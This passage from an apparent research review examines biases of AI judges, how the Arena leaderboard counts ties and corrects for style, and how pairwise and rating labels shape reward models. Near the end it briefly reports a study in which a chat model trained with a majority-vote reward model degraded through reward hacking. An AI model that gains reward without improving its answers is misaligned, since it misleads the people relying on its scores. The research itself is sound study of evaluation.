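| Happy voice | 0.531 | 0.470–0.598 | 0.407 |
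| Sad voice | 0.403 | 0.328–0.555 | 0.217 |

People liked the louder clips about as much as the judges did. Every judge favored richer wording, but people showed no reliable preference for it. The judges did not favor concise clips that the researchers had lengthened with silence or repeated speech, so length alone doesn't explain their choices. People disliked the sad voice more strongly than the judges did.

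When judges scored clips separately, raising the volume barely changed their scores. SQ-LLM gave the louder and original clips the same scores, though it preferred the louder clip in 59.1% of side-by-side comparisons. UniSRM scored the louder clips only 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale. The judges also did not consistently give higher scores to richer wording.

A coarse scale probably explains some of this difference, because it can hide even a strong preference. UniSRM gave the same score to 86% of clips before and after the researchers added a second of silence at each end. In comparisons, however, it strongly favored the clips without added silence, with a preference of 0.069 for the longer clip.

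Separate scoring doesn't always protect a judge from irrelevant features. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clips 0.59 points higher on a ten-point scale when they had an extra half second of silence at each end, but showed no reliable preference in comparisons. Emotional delivery affected the scores of four of the five judges that could score clips separately.

A strong position effect can make a judge look less sensitive to a feature than it is. One judge chose the second clip in 91.6% of its decisive comparisons between concise and richer speech. The researchers averaged the results from both orders so that position wouldn't favor either kind of clip, but a judge that chooses by position alone then averages 0.5, as if it had no preference.

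### More recent judges

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested newer models as judges on answers that differed only in whether they appeared to cite sources. The judges could call a tie. In one example, both answers correctly stated that two filmmakers had the same nationality and gave the same evidence, but the second then repeated the evidence in a block of citations.

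On 200 pairs of this kind, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Even the last two judges were not indifferent, because an indifferent judge would have called ties and rarely or never chosen the cited answer. Source labels had a strong effect even without the full evidence, while extra length without citations did not explain the preference.

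The same judges were much more reliable when the answers differed in quality. In another 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but one included citations and omitted or weakened a step in the evidence. Two human annotators agreed that the more complete answer was better in 91 of these pairs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it every time under ordinary instructions. GPT-5.5's preference for citations was apparently strong enough to decide between equal answers but not to outweigh a missing or weakened step.

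In a third set, which fell between these two, one answer was slightly more specific and the other had citations. People nearly always called these pairs ties, but GPT-5.5 chose the less specific answer with citations in 50.5% of cases. This is close to the problem the inflation hypothesis describes, in which a judge picks a winner based on a difference too small for people to care about.

Zhao and colleagues could remove the preference for citations with stricter instructions, but judges then missed differences that mattered to people. The strictest version told judges to call a tie whenever two answers reached the same correct conclusion and differed only in features such as citations, style or supporting detail. GPT-5.5 then chose the more complete answer in only 2% of the pairs where people preferred it, which follows directly from the instruction. A milder version let judges use the completeness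 of the evidence as a tiebreaker, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still called ties in 28.5% of cases. A judge that calls many ties may therefore be ignoring real differences as well as false ones.

Zhao and colleagues found that newer judges can favor an irrelevant feature in comparisons. They didn't have the judges score answers separately, so their results don't show whether the judges would favor it less when scoring.

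Other tests suggest that a tie option alone has little effect. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), the judge, a 14-billion-parameter model called Phi-4, chose the tie option in 0.3% of its judgments. The published tie rate was 22.8% of matches because the researchers recorded a tie whenever the two presentation orders gave different results, so it mostly measured how often the order changed the winner.

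In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models judged pairs of strong responses to 29 tasks, repeating each judgment 50 times. The responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and neither judge's scores showed a reliable overall difference between them. When the judges compared the responses directly, only 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that task. If the judges had picked winners at random, the figure would have been close to 50%.

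The judges therefore had fairly stable preferences that their scores barely reflected. Those preferences could reflect small differences in quality or irrelevant features. Some of the stability may also come from the order in which the responses were shown, since Yagubyan describes that order as random but treats response A as the one shown first. The study used few tasks, and both judges came from the same company.

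### Comparisons that detect real differences

Many of the winners that comparisons pick when ratings tie can be correct. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses by both rating and comparison. GPT-5 could give scores from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Its scores tied for 59.8% of the pairs, while its comparisons resulted in ties for 3.9%. Landesberg checked the results against the dataset's reference score for each response.

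In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score but their reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared the two responses directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% for the smallest differences in reference score to 94.1% for the largest. Even for the closest pairs, comparison was more accurate than breaking the tie at random.

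By subtraction from the published figures, about 520 pairs tied on both GPT-5's scores and the reference. GPT-5 called so few ties overall in side-by-side comparison that it must have named a winner in at least 60% of these pairs. Some of those winners may be false, but the reference is only an estimate of quality and could have missed some real differences.

The two findings are compatible because a judge that nearly always names a winner will find many small differences that its scores miss, but will also name winners where no difference exists. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many pairs are truly equal and how much harm a false winner does. The advantage of comparison also depended on the task. In a separate test with four responses to choose from, Landesberg accounted for the computation needed to compare every pair, and scoring did better.

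Earlier work had found that judges could rank texts more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ranked 10 documents by writing style and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge them in both formats. The model's agreement with their ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.79 for comparisons and 0.61 for scores from 1 to 10.

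Ignoring ties, that gap means comparison put only about four more of the 45 possible pairs in the right order. In each run, the model also made 45 comparisons but gave 10 scores, and the correct ranking was the researchers' own opinion. The result helps explain why the researchers used comparisons to select training data, but it is weak evidence about judges today.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports a larger test with a more objective standard, the performance of real exam candidates. Six open models judged the difficulty of questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE) and a licensing exam for physician assistants (PANCE). The judges rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 and also compared it with at least 40 others. The comparisons were turned into scores using the Bradley–Terry model.

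Comparison matched the questions' true difficulty better than rating did in 11 of 12 cases (six judges on two exams). For the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, the rank correlation with true difficulty was 0.42 for comparisons and 0.35 for ratings on the USMLE, and 0.44 and 0.41 on the PANCE. Some of this advantage came from having more data, since each question received 40 comparisons but only one rating. With five comparisons per question, comparison still did better in 9 of 12 cases.

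Judges still had trouble with pairs of similar difficulty. Accuracy generally rose with the true difference in difficulty, and the best judge passed 80% when the difference was largest. But judges were not much more likely to give the same answer in both orders when the difference was large. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer in both orders for 82% of the PANCE pairs, but only 54% of those consistent answers were correct. A judge can therefore consistently prefer one of two similar items and be right little more often than chance.

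Comparison may also work unusually well on exam questions. Their writers follow rules against padding, misleading information and accidental clues, so the questions have fewer superficial features to distract a judge than a pair of chatbot answers, one of which might be longer, more confident or full of citations. The medical and adversarial results are consistent with each other if comparison helps a judge notice any difference, whether or not it matters.

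A strong judge may not need comparisons for this task. Claude Opus 5 rated each question once, and its ratings correlated with true difficulty at 0.44 and 0.49 on the two exams' test questions. These correlations matched those of the best predictions Xiong and colleagues made by combining several kinds of evidence from the open models. They didn't ask Claude Opus 5 to compare questions, so we don't know whether comparison would have improved its results.

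### From AI judges to people

AI judges use rating scales differently from people, so their tie rates are limited evidence about human raters. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot answers to 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Native speakers and two AI judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated each answer "yes," "somewhat" or "no" on qualities such as clarity and accuracy. The AI judges rated nearly every answer close to the maximum. Human ratings varied about four times as much relative to their average.

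Across individual answers, each AI judge's ratings also correlated only weakly with people's (about 0.13), while the two AI judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with each other. When an AI judge gives two answers the same high score, it may be giving high scores to almost everything.

Comparisons produced larger gaps between the three chatbots than ratings did, but they did not always make AI judges agree more with people. In average ratings, people and AI judges broadly agreed that Qwen3 was the best, with Sarvam-M close behind. In comparisons, people still favored Qwen3, but GPT-4o favored Sarvam-M. GPT-4o may have weighted qualities differently than people did, or it may have misjudged a small difference between the two chatbots.

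When the AI judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested switched from scoring responses to comparing them, ties fell by at least 80 percentage points. For the people in the study by Bansal and colleagues, the drop was about 10 points. The studies used different responses and scales, so the gap between these figures doesn't precisely measure how people and AI judges differ. But it would be a mistake to expect ties to fall as much among human raters as they did among these judges.

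The speech study is the most direct check, because people and AI judges compared the same kinds of clips. The AI judges' preferences matched people's on volume but not on richer wording. Both preferred louder speech, but that doesn't show that comparison affects them in the same way. The listeners never rated clips one at a time, so the study can't show whether they would have favored volume less if they had.

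The theory of distinction bias doesn't fully apply to AI judges either. It concerns mistaken predictions about experience, and an AI judge's score isn't a report of having used a response. Researchers can show that the judge broke its instructions or disagreed with people, but they need evidence from users to show that it overestimated how much users' experience of the responses would differ.

When AI judges and people share a preference, the judges may have learned it in training. Many language models learn from labels that people gave while comparing responses side by side. If those people favored bold type, perhaps because they found it hard to evaluate a single response on its own, a judge could learn to favor it too without having that difficulty.

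## What leaderboard votes show about close contests

Arena launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. By June 2026, its visitors had cast more than 82 million votes on AI responses. The votes show that some contests between models are close, and that leaderboard gaps depend partly on how the operator counts ties. They can't show whether seeing both answers together caused a preference, because nobody rates the same answers separately.

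### How votes become ranks

In each contest, called a battle, Arena reveals the two models' names only after the visitor votes. Votes cast after the reveal don't count toward the ranking, and neither do votes in a mode where visitors pick the two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company has been converting 10% of its one-model chats into battles since March 2026 and counting the votes from them since May.

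LMArena told users that they might find two responses to be a tie, or find neither up to their standards. Operators and researchers don't all score these two verdicts the same way. Older ranking code, quoted in a Hugging Face discussion called *Human level representation?*, gave each model half a win in both cases. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of about 128,000 Arena comparisons, gives 0.5 for a tie but 0 for "both bad," the same as for a loss. Visitors can skip the vote in the battles that Arena inserts into one-model chats, and Arena discards the skips. Every remaining vote names a winner, so the ranking doesn't count visitors who skip because the answers seem equally good.

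Arena calculates scores from the votes and gives each model a unique rank, however close the scores are. It reports uncertainty separately as a "rank spread," the range from the best to the worst rank that the models' confidence intervals allow. In an example published with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboard, the models in sixth and seventh place scored 1,074.80 and 1,074.48. Although their ranks differ, that gap predicts that the sixth-place model will win only 50.05% of decisive votes against the seventh.

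### How often and by how much

A win rate measures how often voters prefer one model's answers, but not how strongly they prefer them. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B. The two models' answers might be similar on every prompt, with voters leaning slightly toward A each time. Or the answers might be equally good on 80% of prompts, where votes split evenly, and A might be far better on the other 20%, where it wins every vote:

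0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%

In the second case, the difference could matter a great deal to some users. We can't tell the two cases apart from Arena's votes, because the same two models almost never get the same prompt twice. Lee found that for pairs of models with many votes, more than 99.9% of the prompts had appeared only once for that pair. So a close contest between two models doesn't mean that their responses were nearly identical.

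### Two ways to count a tie

Leaderboards often report scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If p is the share of votes that one model wins against another, the gap between their scores is:

Elo gap = 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 - p))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. One point on the scale used earlier equals about 174 Elo points.

Suppose 100 people compare answers from models A and B. Sixty call it a tie, 24 choose A and 16 choose B. The leaderboard operator can drop the ties or count each one as half a win for each model.

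| Treatment of ties | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 24/40 = 60% | 70 |
| Count them as half a win each | (24 + 30)/100 = 54% | 28 |

Both rows come from the same votes, but A's lead is two and a half times as large when the operator drops the ties. The 60% is A's share among voters who named a winner. The 54% is the share A could expect if everyone who called a tie had tossed a coin instead. Neither figure shows that most voters saw no winner. An operator could make that clear by publishing the shares for A, B and ties.

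The lead could also be due to chance. If the models were equally good, 40 decisive votes would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 16 about 27% of the time.

### How common close contests are

Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes. Most contests were not close. The median preference margin was 0.321, which means that the winner took about 82% of the decisive votes. In six pairs (17.6%), the margin was 0.10 or less, so the winner took at most 60%. With so few pairs, the true share of contests this close could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 33%.

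Pairs that were close after 50 votes were still close after more than 200. Lee found a strong correlation (0.93) between the margins after 50 votes and the final margins.

Close contests were also more common in code generation, where 41% of 66 model pairs had a margin of 0.10 or less. For images, the figure was 14.2% of about 5,000 comparisons, each between two models on one prompt. These percentages are rough because Lee included cases with as few as 10 decisive votes in both datasets. Even if two models were equally good, 10 votes would split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

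Dropping ties tends to inflate small leads proportionally more than large ones, because ties are more frequent in close contests. If the leader wins 57% of decisive votes and 21.1% of all votes are ties, the median rate for Lee's close pairs, the lead is 49.0 Elo points without the ties and 38.5 when each tie counts as half a vote for each side. Dropping the ties therefore makes the lead about 27% larger. If the leader wins 82% of decisive votes and 11.4% of all votes are ties, the median rate for all 34 pairs, the lead is 263 points without the ties and about 223 counting them this way, so dropping them makes it 18% larger.

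Lee measured how the treatment of ties affects the closest contests using the 10th percentile, the margin that only a tenth of pairs fall below. It was 0.133 when ties were dropped and 0.105 when they counted as half votes. The exact values are uncertain, since Lee's main analysis, which also dropped ties, put the same percentile at 0.082, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.057 to 0.186.

Small margins take many votes to confirm. Lee's formula for the number of decisive votes required is 2.63/m², where m is the margin above 50%, so a 56% win rate requires about 731. In Lee's example, the 56% comes from a pilot with 50 votes. Winning 28 of 50 votes is compatible with a true win rate from about 42% to 70%, so the pilot gives only a rough idea of how many votes the full test will need.

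Counting ties as half votes doesn't necessarily make a preference harder to detect, because it reduces the random variation in the result as well as the margin. Lee estimated that the number of judgments needed at the 10th percentile would rise from 186 to 300, but the formula assumes that every vote is a win or a loss, so the increase reflects only the smaller margin.

The two effects roughly cancel out. In the example with 60 ties, the margin without ties is 0.10, so the test requires 263 decisive votes, or about 657 votes in total when 60% are ties. When ties count as half votes, the margin is 0.04 and the formula gives 1,644 votes, but the actual variance is only 40% of what the formula assumes, and correcting for this brings the total back to about 657. The treatment of ties therefore changes the size of the reported lead much more than the strength of the evidence that a lead exists.

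### What a tie means

In chess, a draw suggests that two players are about equally strong, and Elo ratings move closer together after one. After each contest, the system updates a player's rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (result - expected result)

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and K controls how much each result changes the ratings. If a model has a 64% chance of winning and K is 10, a tie lowers its rating by 1.4 points and raises its opponent's by the same amount.

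Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether a tie between chatbots should have this effect. They used about 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets, covering text models, search models and models that interpret images. Roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each dataset were ties. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings.

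Leaving the ratings unchanged after ties improved predictions, even though the predictions still covered ties. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% across four rating systems, so the absolute differences were small. For example, the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy on search votes rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Removing the same number of votes at random did not help, which suggests that updating on ties had made the ratings less accurate.

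Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity to find out what ties depended on. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. Ties were less common only when the gap was among the largest 10%, and then by at most 11%.

This seems to conflict with Lee's finding that ties are concentrated in close contests. The difference may be partly because Lee measured closeness from the votes between the two models, while Tang and colleagues used each model's overall rating. Lee's pairs also included many one-sided contests, which would make a link between closeness and ties easier to see. The two analyses may also define ties differently, since a median tie rate of 11.4% is far below 30% to 40%. For example, Lee may have left out votes that both answers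 were bad.

A tie can be the right label for two responses but reveal little about which model is better. If both models tell a cook to boil an egg for 10 minutes, the responses are tied, but that is little help in predicting which model would give better tax advice. Ignoring ties may therefore produce a better ranking of models, but it also discards evidence of how often users would have been equally happy with either answer.

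### Corrections for length and style

Votes also depend on presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how models would rank if their answers looked alike. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes:

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB + g × d)))

Here d is the difference in length divided by the combined length of both answers. It is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The effect of length, g, is estimated from the votes together with the models' scores. If g is positive, longer answers tend to win, and part of a wordy model's success is attributed to length. The full correction also includes the number of headers, lists and bold elements.

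Length had the largest effect by far. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

Arena later added emojis and tone to the correction. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That is equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points, more than the 63 points between first and tenth place in the *Arena-Rank* example. But the 64% is a raw win rate, so the cheerful answers may have won partly because their content was better. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, possibly because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

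Votes on a second leaderboard show similar effects. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare their current model's answer with another model's. Users can choose either answer, "both good" or "both bad." A response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its competitor and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Correcting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Correcting for formatting raised o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

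Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may have taken the wait as a sign of more careful thought, but acknowledges that some other difference between the models could explain the result.

These corrections can remove too much. If a model explains its reasoning step by step, its answers may be both longer and more accurate, and a correction for length could penalize a real improvement. Li and colleagues note that they can't rule this out because their analysis is observational. The effect of style also varies by task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying the correction by default on its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected those votes differently. In July 2026, Arena announced in its *Product Changelog* a separate ranking by factual accuracy, which measures one part of substance directly.

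### Why votes can't isolate the effect of comparison

A preference for long or cheerful answers doesn't show that comparison inflated the difference. Visitors might like a cheerful answer just as much if it were the only one they saw. Or they might notice the tone only because the other answer is drier, as the theory of distinction bias would predict. To distinguish these explanations, Arena would need ratings of the same answers from people who each saw only one.

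Some decisive votes in Arena's data do depend on something other than the answers. In the battles inserted into one-model chats, voters favored the response on the left. They also favored models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, though this could be partly because those models continued the conversation more smoothly. Arena estimates both effects and adjusts the scores for them. This can remove the average advantage of being on the left, but it can't identify which voters would otherwise have called a tie.

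Battles between a model and itself could show how often voters name a winner when neither side should have an advantage on average. These battles occur occasionally when Arena runs the same model through two different connections, and Arena has filtered them out of the rankings since October 2025. They would be imperfect controls, because the same model can give a better answer one time than another.

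Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents by signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again. These signals are closer to separate evaluation, because they can come from a person working with one agent. But they come from different tasks than the chat votes, so comparing the two rankings wouldn't isolate the effect of seeing answers side by side.

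## What happens when reward models are trained on each kind of label

Arena scores each model from many votes. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, and *ResponseRank* notes that it usually learns from pairs compared only once. What it learns from a close pair depends on the training formula and on how developers handle disagreements and ties.

### The pairwise loss

Training lowers a number called the loss, which falls as the reward model's scores fit the labels better. For a pair in which A beat B, the standard loss is:

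loss = -log s(rA - rB)

Here log is the natural logarithm and s is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, so s(rA - rB) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that A wins.

| A's lead in score | Estimated probability that A wins | Loss | Rate at which the loss falls as the lead grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
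| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so a single label puts no upper limit on the score gap. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) identifies a related weakness in the standard loss, which treats all pairs alike however much the two responses differ in quality.

A reward model trained on ratings has a fixed target for each response. On the 0-to-1 scale that Bansal and colleagues used, a rating of 6 out of 7 becomes 0.83. If both egg answers received a 6, the best prediction is 0.83 for each, and any gap between the two predictions increases the loss.

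Repeated comparisons can also limit the gap if raters disagree. If six of ten raters choose egg answer B, the average loss is lowest when B's score is ln(6/4), or 0.41, higher than A's. Widening the gap further raises the loss on the four labels for A by more than it lowers the loss on the six labels for B.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when raters never disagree. If B always wins, only an infinite lead fits the labels perfectly. Labels can be unanimous by chance when there are few of them. Suppose 80% of people would choose B, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. Three raters will still all choose B 51% of the time, and their labels then won't reflect the 20% of people who would disagree.

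The size of the gap matters in the next stage, when developers train the chat model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. In the analysis by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, ideal training multiplies the odds of producing B instead of A by:

exp((rB - rA)/τ)

A larger τ means a stronger penalty. Suppose the chat model initially gives the two egg answers equally often, and B leads by 0.41. If τ is 1, the trained model gives B 60% of the time, the same as B's share of the vote. If τ is 0.1, it gives B 98% of the time. Training can therefore turn a modest preference into nearly uniform behavior even if the reward model measured that preference correctly. If B's lead is infinite, the trained model always gives B, however strong the penalty.

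In practice, the gaps between reward model scores stay far from infinite, partly because developers restrain the scores during training. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the danger is greater in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their alternative, IPO, uses the probability of winning in place of the Bradley–Terry score. A probability can't exceed 1, so even a unanimous vote has a limited effect.

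### From a slight preference to a learned reward

A reward model scores a response from its text, so what it learns from one pair affects its scores for others. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs of near-identical responses, each pair labeled once. One response in each pair has bold type, and it wins 600 times. If nothing else consistently separates winners from losers, the model fits the labels best by adding 0.41 points for bold type. The 400 losses keep that gap from growing, much as disagreement among ten raters did for the egg answers. The model will then add about the same amount to bold responses to new questions.

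This assumes that the model learns the shared feature instead of memorizing individual labels. Memorization becomes more likely with longer training. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes training reward models for only one pass over the data because longer training could lead to overfitting.

The learned reward reflects how consistently raters favor a feature, which may have little to do with how much they care about it. Suppose raters who must choose between near-identical responses pick the one with bold type 90% of the time, as a tiebreaker. Bold type is worth ln(90/10), or 2.2 points. In other pairs, one response contains a factual error that half the raters notice. Those who notice it choose the correct response and the rest split evenly, so the correct response wins 75% of the time. Avoiding the error is worth ln(75/25), or 1.1 points. If the reward model adds the two effects together,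 it will score a response with bold type and the error above a plain response without the error, even though a rater who noticed the error would have chosen the plain one.

More labels don't correct a preference that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about raters working under stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If stress shifts judgments in random directions, the effects average out as the dataset grows, but if it consistently favors one kind of response, the reward model learns that bias even when raters work independently. They haven't tested this hypothesis, but the same reasoning applies to a shared taste for bold type.

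### An early test of ratings and comparisons

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. There were too few human labels for training, so they used about 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers dropped comparisons labeled "equal," which the pairwise loss can't use. Since 47% of the comparisons were ties, roughly 25,000 would have remained.

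Alpaca-7B then generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, by comparing or rating them. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a response picked at random from the 64.

| How people judged the responses | Gain from the comparison-trained reward model | Gain from the rating-trained reward model |
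|---|---|---|
| Comparing | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| Rating | 4.3 | 5.0 |

The comparison-trained model did better by 5.9 points when people compared responses, and the rating-trained model did better by 0.7 points when people rated them. The 0.7-point lead is too small to mean much, because with 553 instructions, chance alone can move a win rate by about 4 points in either direction.

The gain from the rating-trained model hardly changed (5.3 and 5.0), while the gain from the comparison-trained model fell by more than half. A coarse rating scale could hide some of the improvement, but it should have reduced both gains. The comparison-trained model may therefore have learned to favor qualities that people value more when they see two responses together. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they converted the ratings into winners and losers before training, so the different loss functions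 probably don't fully explain the result.

The experiment can't show whether the comparison-trained model exaggerated gaps between responses, because choosing the best of 64 uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every gap would leave the choice unchanged. But if several of the 64 responses are equally good, even a bonus of 0.01 points for bold type could decide which one the user sees.

### Training on the strength of a preference

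One way to distinguish trivial wins from large ones is to ask raters how much better the winner is. Meta did this for Llama 2, collecting more than a million comparisons. Annotators had to choose a response and then describe it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (an option that also covered "unsure"). Meta added a margin, m, to the loss:

loss = -log s(rA - rB - m)

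In the version with larger margins, the margin m was 3 for the strongest preferences, 2 and 1 for weaker ones, and 0 for negligible ones. When m is 3, the preferred response must score 3 points higher than the other to get the same loss as a tie under the standard formula. This encourages larger gaps for strong preferences, but it leaves the loss for negligible preferences unchanged, so they can still produce large gaps.

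The next table shows how often Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators' choices.

| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| Larger margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% |

The improvement was small, and accuracy on the closest pairs fell slightly. The margin also pushed scores toward two extremes, which Meta warned could affect later training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of reward models because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

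On the closest pairs, both versions did little better than guessing. Such pairs became much more common as Llama 2 improved and annotators had to choose between two good responses. Although the reward model learned from comparisons, its scores still tracked absolute quality. When people rated single responses from 1 to 7, higher-rated responses generally had higher reward scores.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings and preferences collected for the same responses. Annotators saw two responses together, scored each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, and then chose between them. They could say that the winner was slightly better, better or much better, or that neither response was valid, but they couldn't call two valid responses equally good. Because annotators could see both responses during both tasks, the study compares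 label formats but can't show the effect of seeing responses separately.

The researchers trained reward models with three versions of the pairwise loss: the standard loss, the loss with Llama 2's margin, and the loss multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. Multiplying the loss has much the same effect as repeating stronger labels. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better one is known.

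| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, standard loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss with a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons did about equally well once training took the strength of preferences into account. Differences of a few tenths of a point on a test of 2,985 pairs could easily be chance. Using both kinds of label gave the best result, which Wang and colleagues attribute to each containing information the other lacks. For example, 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had an overall winner in the comparisons.

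Some of those winners could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per pair and averaged the three most similar. If five annotators guess, each calling one response "slightly better", at least three will pick the same response, so the pair will always have a winner.

The rating-trained model's scores usually fell between 0 and 4, and each number had a meaning, such as 3 for "mostly helpful." By contrast, one comparison-trained model gave scores from -33.5 to 2.7, which are useful only for comparing responses to the same question.

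Ratings can also determine how much each comparison counts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) labels responses good, normal or bad. In one version of its pairwise loss, a pair has a weight of 1 if the labels match, 3 if they are adjacent, and 10 if one response is good and the other bad. This gives close pairs less influence when preference labels conflict, but the loss for each pair still sets no upper limit on the gap between the two responses' scores.

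### Keeping or removing disagreement

When several raters judge each pair, developers can train on the share of votes for each response, called a soft label, or on the majority vote. They can also keep only the pairs on which all raters agree. Suppose three raters judge each near-identical pair and each has a 60% chance of choosing the response with bold type. The choice of labels changes how much the reward model learns to value bold type:

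| Labels used for training | Share won by bold type | Learned reward for bold type |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| Majority vote | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 77.1% | 1.22 |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row, but majority voting increases the reward by half and keeping only unanimous pairs triples it, because both remove evidence that raters disagreed. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) therefore uses vote shares as the training target, to reproduce disagreement instead of treating it as error.

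Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models on the same pairs, using either vote shares or majority votes as labels. As expected, vote shares produced smaller gaps. The next table gives accuracy on the benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P for reward models built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench | PPE-P |
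|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| MultiPref | Majority vote | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | Vote shares | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority vote | 77.7% | 60.3% |

Neither kind of label was always more accurate, but majority votes made the reward model overconfident on PPE-P. Fang and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. After training on MultiPref, the model scored 0.236 on PPE-P with vote shares and 0.295 with majority votes. The majority-trained model was right more often than chance, but its probabilities were less accurate than predicting 50% for every pair. On RewardBench, however, majority votes gave the better Brier score with the same training data.

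The difference also mattered when Fang and colleagues trained a chat model with reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. The chat model trained with the majority-vote reward model soon got worse. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without improving its answers. They measured quality with another reward model, so people might not have seen the same decline. The reward models did about equally well at selecting the best of several responses, which depends only on the order of scores.

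An even vote split could mean that raters don't care which response wins, or that half of them strongly prefer each one. The standard model learns a score gap of zero in both cases. Fang and colleagues addressed this by estimating an average score and a spread for each response. Comparisons alone can't determine both, since doubling all the scores and spreads leaves every win probability unchanged, so they added two coarse absolute labels, which record whether a response exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one.

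For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 16% chance of exceeding the second. If the distribution is a bell curve, its average and standard deviation must both be 1. On MultiPref, a model that estimated the average and spread without these labels reached 73.2% accuracy on RewardBench, and adding them raised accuracy to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so some of the improvement may come from what those models had already learned.

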